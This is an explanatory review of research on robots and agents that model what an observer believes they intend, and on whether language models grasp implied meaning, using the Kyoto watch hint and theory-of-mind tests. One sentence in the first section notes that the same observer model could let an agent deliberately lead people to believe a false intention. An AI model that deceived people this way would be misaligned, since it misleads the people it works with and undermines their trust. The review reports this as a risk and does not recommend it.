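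Twelve students then watched the three kinds of motion and pressed a key when they thought they knew the target. The results were more mixed:

- When both fruits were in view, PublicSelf and FalseProjective motion both let people identify the target sooner than ordinary motion.
- When only the target was in view, FalseProjective motion slowed people down. The researchers had expected it to cause more wrong answers too, but it didn't, perhaps because people waited until they were sure.
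- When only the other fruit was in view, ordinary motion led every participant to a wrong answer within two seconds. PublicSelf and FalseProjective motion both reduced the errors, but only PublicSelf motion also sped up correct answers.

The students rated PublicSelf and FalseProjective motion as clearer than ordinary motion, with no significant difference between the two. So the study gives some evidence that modelling the observer's view helps people understand sooner, but no evidence that it makes them more accurate than FalseProjective motion does, or that they notice the difference. The agent's task was also easy, because it knew where both fruits were and the observer stood still and only watched.

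Fukuchi and colleagues point out that the same calculation that helps an agent communicate honestly could also help it mislead people. The agent would choose actions that maximise the probability people assign to a false intention instead of the true one.

### Observer-aware agents in 2025 and 2026

Several groups now work on agents that take an observer's beliefs into account, mostly without building on PublicSelf. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) presents a general planning framework for cases in which the observer sees only part of the scene. The framework can handle goals that change along the way. Its agent knows the full state of the world, as the agent in the 2022 paper does, and also knows exactly what the observer sees.

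They tested the framework in simulated mazes, without human participants. In one maze, the observer could see only a single row of squares. An agent heading for the left-hand goal returned several times to the leftmost visible square before going on, because each appearance made the simulated observer more confident. A real person might find this baffling. The students in the 2018 experiment lost confidence when an agent kept changing direction, a reaction that this kind of simulated observer would not reveal.

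Tests with people have produced clearer benefits in narrower tasks. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied robot arms for people with motor impairments. The user steers with a joystick, and the robot infers the goal and helps, moving in a way that shows which goal it has inferred. In a simulation with 20 participants and two neighbouring targets, people identified the inferred goal in 54% of trials with ordinary assistance, barely better than chance, and in 96% to 99% with legible motion.

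When fifteen people then used a real robot arm, legible motion reduced their control effort by 27%, but the task took 12% longer. Some people in the simulation found the most legible motion too assertive. Liu and colleagues didn't test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong, which is when a forceful movement would be hardest to resist.

The recent work closest to PublicSelf is Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni's *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026), in which a person teaches an agent a rule for sorting cards. The agent tracks what the teacher thinks it has learned, allowing for errors in the teacher's reasoning, such as looking only for evidence that fits what they already expect. When it detects a likely misunderstanding, it tells the teacher what they seem to want it to know and which other possibility it hasn't yet ruled out.

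The researchers analysed data from 30 participants, who chose more informative cards when they taught this agent than when they taught versions without the nested model, and rated its feedback as more useful. But they were no more confident that they understood what the agent knew, and many couldn't tell the agents apart. The study still goes further than the 2018 experiment by showing that an agent's estimate of what someone thinks of it can change what that person does next.

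An agent can also learn about people's impressions from their ratings, without reconstructing their reasoning. In *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions*, Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026) used 2,964 samples from 60 people who had followed a robot through a virtual warehouse. Their model predicts whether a person will find the robot competent and its intention clear, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.75 for clarity and 0.78 for competence. When it predicted a poor impression of the robot's competence, it could suggest a different movement. In an online study, these changes raised ratings by 83% for behaviour that had looked incompetent. Unlike PublicSelf, the model predicts how clear an intention seems, not which intention people have in mind, so the robot in the opening scene could not use it to learn that its colleague was thinking of a pear.

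The question still matters for larger and more capable models. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) treats as an open question whether the large models that now control robots can produce movements whose purpose people can read, since most of these models learn to complete tasks, not to be understood. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) note that language models have succeeded on theory-of-mind tests, but that this doesn't show robust social reasoning over a sustained interaction. They recommend combining such models with an explicit record of what a partner believes and wants, which the agent can revise as evidence arrives.

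It is also unclear how many levels of nesting are worth including. *Simulation Analysis of Multi-level Intention Estimation Agent Behavior Strategies* (Itoda and Watanabe, 2025) varies the depth in a simulated group task to measure its effect on success and completion time. Every extra level adds computation, and PublicSelf already needed heavy simplification to handle four pieces of fruit.

Jung (2026), in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, raises a more basic objection. Much of this research assumes that behaviour has a fixed meaning that a passive observer can decode by inferring the mental state behind it. Jung argues that people usually establish what an action means by responding to each other. For example, a raised hand becomes a greeting when someone returns it. He doesn't reject theory of mind, but he expects robots that rely on it to handle only a limited range of social situations.

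This objection applies directly to PublicSelf, whose observer watches from a fixed position and never responds. One might have expected Osawa to raise it himself, since he holds that interaction is the essence of intelligence. In the scene with the pear, the robot could simply stop and turn towards its colleague, who would then hold out the pear or wave the robot on. A model like PublicSelf could still help the robot detect a possible misunderstanding worth stopping for, but it would need to treat the colleague's response as new evidence, which the published versions don't do.

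## Does a model of the other person help a language model grasp implied meaning?

A guest has spent two hours at a house in Kyoto when the host remarks, "That's a very fine watch you're wearing." The host wants the guest to look at the watch, notice the time and go home. Kyoto people have a reputation in Japan for hints like this. A guest who just thanks the host for the compliment has missed the hint.

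Ayu Iida and Osawa use this scene to test whether an agent can respond to implied meaning, with a language model playing the guest. The PublicSelf agent had to work out what its observer might believe, but Iida and Osawa (2026) state the beliefs and desires outright in *大規模言語モデルの性能に伴って向上しない意図推定能力は認知モデルと統合することで向上する* ("Intention inference, which does not improve with the performance of large language models, improves through integration with a cognitive model"). The host believes that the visitor is a guest and that two hours have passed, and wants the guest to leave soon. The guest believes that he has been there for about two hours and doesn't want the host to think badly of him.

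The cognitive model follows the BDI model and divides the guest's work among three modules. The last column shows what a tactful guest might come up with.

| Module | Input | Output | In the Kyoto scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention inference | The host's words, beliefs and desires | The host's intention | To get the guest to leave without saying so |
| Intention generation | The guest's own beliefs and desires, and the host's inferred intention | The guest's intention | To leave promptly and politely |
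| Utterance generation | The guest's intention and the host's words | A reply | "Thank you. Oh, is that the time? I should be going." |

In the second module, the guest decides what to do from the inferred intention alone, without seeing the host's words, so the compliment can't distract him. The third module includes the host's words again because the reply has to follow from them.

### LEC, CEL and the baseline

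In LEC ("LLM Embedded in Cognitive Model"), a language model carries out each module, and an ordinary program runs the modules in order, passing each output to the next module. In CEL ("Cognitive Model Embedded in LLM"), the researchers describe all three modules in a single prompt and instruct one language model to work through them in order, writing out every input and output.

The baseline receives the same beliefs and desires but no cognitive model. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers assembled all the prompts from the same blocks of text, but one difference remains. The instruction for the baseline, a single dialogue system, is to give a reply that fits the partner's utterance, and it lists only that utterance as the input. The instruction for LEC's first module also lists the host's beliefs and desires. LEC therefore directs the model's attention to what the host wants, while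 the baseline has the same information but isn't told to use it.

Iida, Kohei Okuoka, Satoko Fukuda, Takashi Omori, Ryoichi Nakashima and Osawa introduced the two methods in *Integrating Large Language Model and Mental Model of Others* (2024), using the web version of ChatGPT. Besides the Kyoto scene, they wrote two others. In one, the speaker is a *tsundere*, a person who can't express their feelings honestly. In the other, a manager avoids giving a subordinate a direct instruction for fear of being accused of harassment.

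The researchers first gave the model each utterance alone and confirmed that its replies didn't fit the hidden beliefs and desires by chance. When they supplied those beliefs and desires, the baseline still followed the literal words. LEC in particular gave natural replies that took the beliefs and desires into account. In his report to the university, Osawa claims a confirmed improvement only for LEC.

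They could not control the model's settings in the web version. *The Impact of Parameters on Methods for Integrating Large Language Models* (Iida and Osawa, 2025) reports a follow-up that used OpenAI's programming interface to vary three settings of one model. LEC had a high success rate throughout.

### Nine hundred replies about a watch

The 2026 study extended this to three OpenAI models, gpt-3.5-turbo, gpt-4.1 and gpt-5.2, but used only the Kyoto scene. The researchers varied three settings one at a time: temperature (how random the output is), top P (which limits the model to its more probable next words) and maximum output length. This gave ten combinations of settings. They ran each combination ten times for every pairing of the three models and three agents, collecting 900 replies.

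Iida judged the replies by hand and discussed the difficult ones with Osawa. A reply counted as a success if it contained words or phrases that showed an understanding of the hint. It counted as a breakdown if it was empty or garbled, or if the agent mixed up who was who. All other replies counted as failures.

The baseline's best success rate was 0.6 on both gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-5.2. It did worse on gpt-4.1 than on gpt-3.5-turbo in every setting. LEC did at least as well as the baseline under all conditions, and it did slightly better on gpt-4.1 than on gpt-3.5-turbo. CEL performed poorly on gpt-3.5-turbo but improved greatly on gpt-4.1. At the highest temperature, breakdowns became more common on all three models.

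Iida and Osawa think CEL's long prompt left gpt-3.5-turbo short of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. However, the prompt blocks they print take up only about a page, so the older model may instead have struggled to follow so many instructions at once. Either way, the result favours LEC for small or cheap models, because each call gives the model only one task.

### Does the ability really not improve with scale?

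The paper's title states that the ability to infer intentions doesn't improve as language models get better, but the conclusion is only that it may not.

The drop from gpt-3.5-turbo to gpt-4.1 is probably real for this prompt. If the two models were equally good, the older one would do better in all ten settings only about once in a thousand tries. This surprising result supports the claim that a generally better model can be worse at a task of this kind.

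The tie between gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-5.2 is much weaker evidence. Each rate comes from ten replies, so 0.6 means six successes, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 80%. It is also the best result from ten settings, which tends to overstate the true rate. A model that succeeded 40% of the time in every setting would have about an 84% chance of scoring at least six out of ten in one or more of them. Two models with quite different abilities could easily have the same best score.

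Another problem is that gpt-5.2 almost certainly replied without reasoning first, that is, without writing out intermediate working that the user doesn't normally see. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, the default setting for reasoning is "none". A post in the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 not working with reusable prompts in responses api* quotes OpenAI's documentation as saying that temperature and top P work only with that setting. Iida and Osawa varied both and don't mention turning reasoning on. Their result is therefore little evidence of how the model would do if it could reason about the host's remark. OpenAI has since released newer models, including GPT-5.6, which it recommends on its *GPT-5.2* page instead of gpt-5.2.

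The missing reasoning also makes LEC's advantage harder to interpret. LEC calls the language model three times and produces two intermediate results before it replies. CEL writes out the same steps in one call, while the baseline has to reply immediately. Some of the benefit may come from doing any intermediate work, rather than from having a model of the other person. One could test this with a baseline that also makes three calls but has generic instructions, such as to summarise the situation, make a plan and then reply. If LEC still did better, the difference could be attributed to the model of the other person.

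Research on theory of mind has produced a different result on model size. In *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), on four-option multiple-choice questions about characters' mental states. Without any special help, the smaller version scored 56.1% on questions about intentions in dialogues and the larger scored 85.3%. On similar questions about stories, they scored 56.0% and 79.8%. Because the two models belong to the same family, comparing them better isolates the effect of size than comparing three generations of OpenAI models.

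Language models have also done well at recognising implied meaning. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature*, Yue, Song and colleagues tested models on dialogue from a Chinese sitcom. GPT-4 answered 94% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, about the same as people. In *生成AI時代のインタラクションサイエンス* ("Interaction science in the age of generative AI"), Oka (2026) argues that language models now handle implied meaning without explicit rules, but warns that fluency alone doesn't make an interaction trustworthy.

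These findings conflict with the Kyoto result less directly than they appear to, because choosing the right interpretation from a list is easier than acting on it unprompted. A model might correctly infer that the host wants the guest to leave, yet still reply with thanks because people usually respond to compliments that way. Iida and Osawa scored only the final reply. Asking the baseline model "What does the host want?" would show whether it failed to infer the intention or inferred it but didn't use it. Both are failures in a companion robot, but they need different fixes, and only a failure to infer the intention would show that this ability had stopped improving.

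### What if the host just likes the watch?

Every trial in the 2026 study contained a hint. An agent that took any remark about a watch as a request to leave would have had a perfect score, even though it would also leave when the host was interested in the watch. An obvious companion test would keep the conversation the same but give the host that interest, so the agent should stay and talk. LEC might well pass, since its first module would receive a different desire, but the study didn't include this test.

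Being told the host's desire also makes the agent's task much easier. The agent is told that the host wants the guest to go home soon, so it only has to connect the compliment with that wish, whereas a real guest has to infer the wish from the hour, the empty teacups and the host's tone. The prompt includes a warning that the mental states the agent attributes to the other person are suppositions and may be wrong, but in this scene they are always correct. Iida and Osawa acknowledge the gap and leave inferring the beliefs and desires to future work.

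People also hold false beliefs, and an agent has to distinguish these from the facts. A standard test is the Sally–Anne task, which works like the example of the moved keys, except that Anne moves Sally's ball. Iida and Osawa cite evidence that language models do much worse when a character's belief is false, and research in which some models perform at about the level of a six-year-old on certain versions of the task. *From Doubt to Action* (2025), by Wang, Ashihara, Omori and Osawa, presents the DIVE protocol, a method for making language models handle false beliefs more reliably. The Kyoto scene can't show whether LEC needs such help, because the host has no false beliefs.

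A mentoring system from Osawa's laboratory uses what students say to help them define the problem they want to investigate. Hinano Koga, Okuoka and Osawa described it at a workshop of the 2025 International Conference on Human-Agent Interaction. A language model asks questions that make students reflect, and switches to active listening when their answers give little detail. In an experiment on a university course, students who used the system gained significantly more confidence in their objectives than students whose mentor only listened. Both groups improved in depth of thinking, with no significant difference between them. The system adapts to how much students say, which is much simpler than inferring what they want, but nobody has to tell it what they want in advance.

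### More scenes and more languages

Iida and Osawa have been working on some of these weaknesses. In August 2024 they were planning a database of situations with implied meanings, because they had tested only three. A 2025 paper examined whether they could build a large dataset and score the replies automatically, and the dataset was still in progress in March 2026. Scoring by hand becomes impractical with so many situations, so Iida also tried language models as judges. In a preliminary study she presented at the International Conference on Human-Agent Interaction in 2025, the models' judgements were similar to those of human evaluators.

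All the original prompts were in Japanese, so the method may depend on the language. In *LLM multilingual comparison in intent understanding tasks*, Sumi, Iida and colleagues (2024) found differences between languages, particularly in situations unique to Japanese. They later ran all three scenes with gpt-4.1 in Japanese, English, German, Italian, French and Chinese. With a cognitive model, the agents did well in all six languages on the Kyoto hint and the cautious manager, but in the *tsundere* scene they often took the words literally in Italian, French and Chinese.

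Iida and Osawa say that every language in the multilingual work showed the same tendency as Japanese. Their summary omits the *tsundere* result, perhaps the most interesting one. Unfamiliarity with Japanese culture can't fully explain that result, because the Kyoto hint is at least as culturally specific as the *tsundere*. It may be easier to see why a host who wants a guest to leave would mention a watch than why someone fond of you would be rude. If so, supplying the speaker's desires helps most when the words follow directly from the desire.

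### A single sentence instead of three modules

Shinoda and colleagues at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT found a much simpler way to improve theory of mind. They start the model's answer with "Let's put ourselves in Sally's shoes", replacing Sally with whichever character the question concerns, and let the model continue. This technique, called prefilling, constrains the model more than an instruction does, because the model has to continue from words that are already part of its answer.

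On questions about mental states in dialogues, this raised the smaller Llama model's average from 54.9% to 67.5%. But starting the answer with "Let's think step-by-step" raised it to 64.0%, so most of the gain came from getting the model to think before it answered. This gives some reason to suspect the same of LEC. The larger model's average rose only from 81.4% to 83.1%, but the step-by-step opening slightly lowered it, so considering a particular person's point of view seems to have helped that model in a way that thinking in general didn't.

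Shinoda and colleagues also found that longer reasoning wasn't consistently more accurate. When they replaced the person's name with "others", the smaller model's score on a dialogue test fell from 62.8% to 29.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Osawa could take some encouragement from this result, which suggests that a model does better when it has to reason about one particular person.

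LEC needs only ordinary prompts, so it can be used with OpenAI's models, which don't support prefilling. When Shinoda and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the prefilling sentence as an ordinary instruction, its average score barely changed on the dialogue questions and fell from 60.2% to 56.3% on the stories. Nobody has compared LEC and prefilling on the same task, and the multiple-choice tests don't require the model to say anything to the person whose meaning it is working out.

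Another simple option is to explain a linguistic theory of implied meaning in the prompt. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating, so if a remark seems beside the point, they look for the speaker's reason for making it. Researchers could prompt the model to do the same. This approach wouldn't need a list of the host's desires, so it would be useful to compare with LEC when the agent doesn't have one.

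Pan and Bergen (2025), in *Are explicit belief representations necessary*, provide independent support for representing beliefs explicitly. They studied how listeners infer what a speaker believes. For example, someone who asks "Does Ann know that Ben has left?" usually thinks that Ben has left. A Bayesian model with explicit beliefs captured the variation in people's judgements better than language models did. Aiba, Saito and Minematsu (2026) also combine the BDI model with language models, to generate the kind of comment a supervisor might make after a student's presentation. Neither study tests LEC, but both make it more plausible that a language model could benefit from a separate account of what someone believes and wants.

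### Do higher theory-of-mind scores mean better conversation?

A method that improves theory-of-mind scores may not make an agent a better partner. Iseno, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models three theory-of-mind tests and six dialogue tasks in *Theory of mindのベンチマーク指標は対話能力と関係があるのか* ("Are theory-of-mind benchmarks related to dialogue ability?"). In one task, two players each have a list of friends and must find the friend they share. The models' average dialogue performance correlated at 0.85 with their scores on the test based on conversations, and at 0.66 and 0.45 with their scores on the two tests based on stories.

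With only seven models, a correlation has to exceed 0.75 to be statistically significant, so only the first of these is. Part of that correlation may also reflect general competence, since a model that keeps track of facts well probably does better in general. In one of the story tests, scores on questions about the actual state of the world correlated with dialogue performance at 0.84, slightly more than scores on questions about what a character believed (0.80).

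Scores on questions about what one person thinks another person thinks had almost no correlation with dialogue performance in the two story tests, but a correlation of 0.75 in the conversation test. Iseno and colleagues don't conclude that such reasoning is unnecessary, because their tasks were all cooperative and may not have called for it. Players looking for a mutual friend can just say what they know, while the Kyoto host who brings up a guest's watch relies on the guest to work out why.
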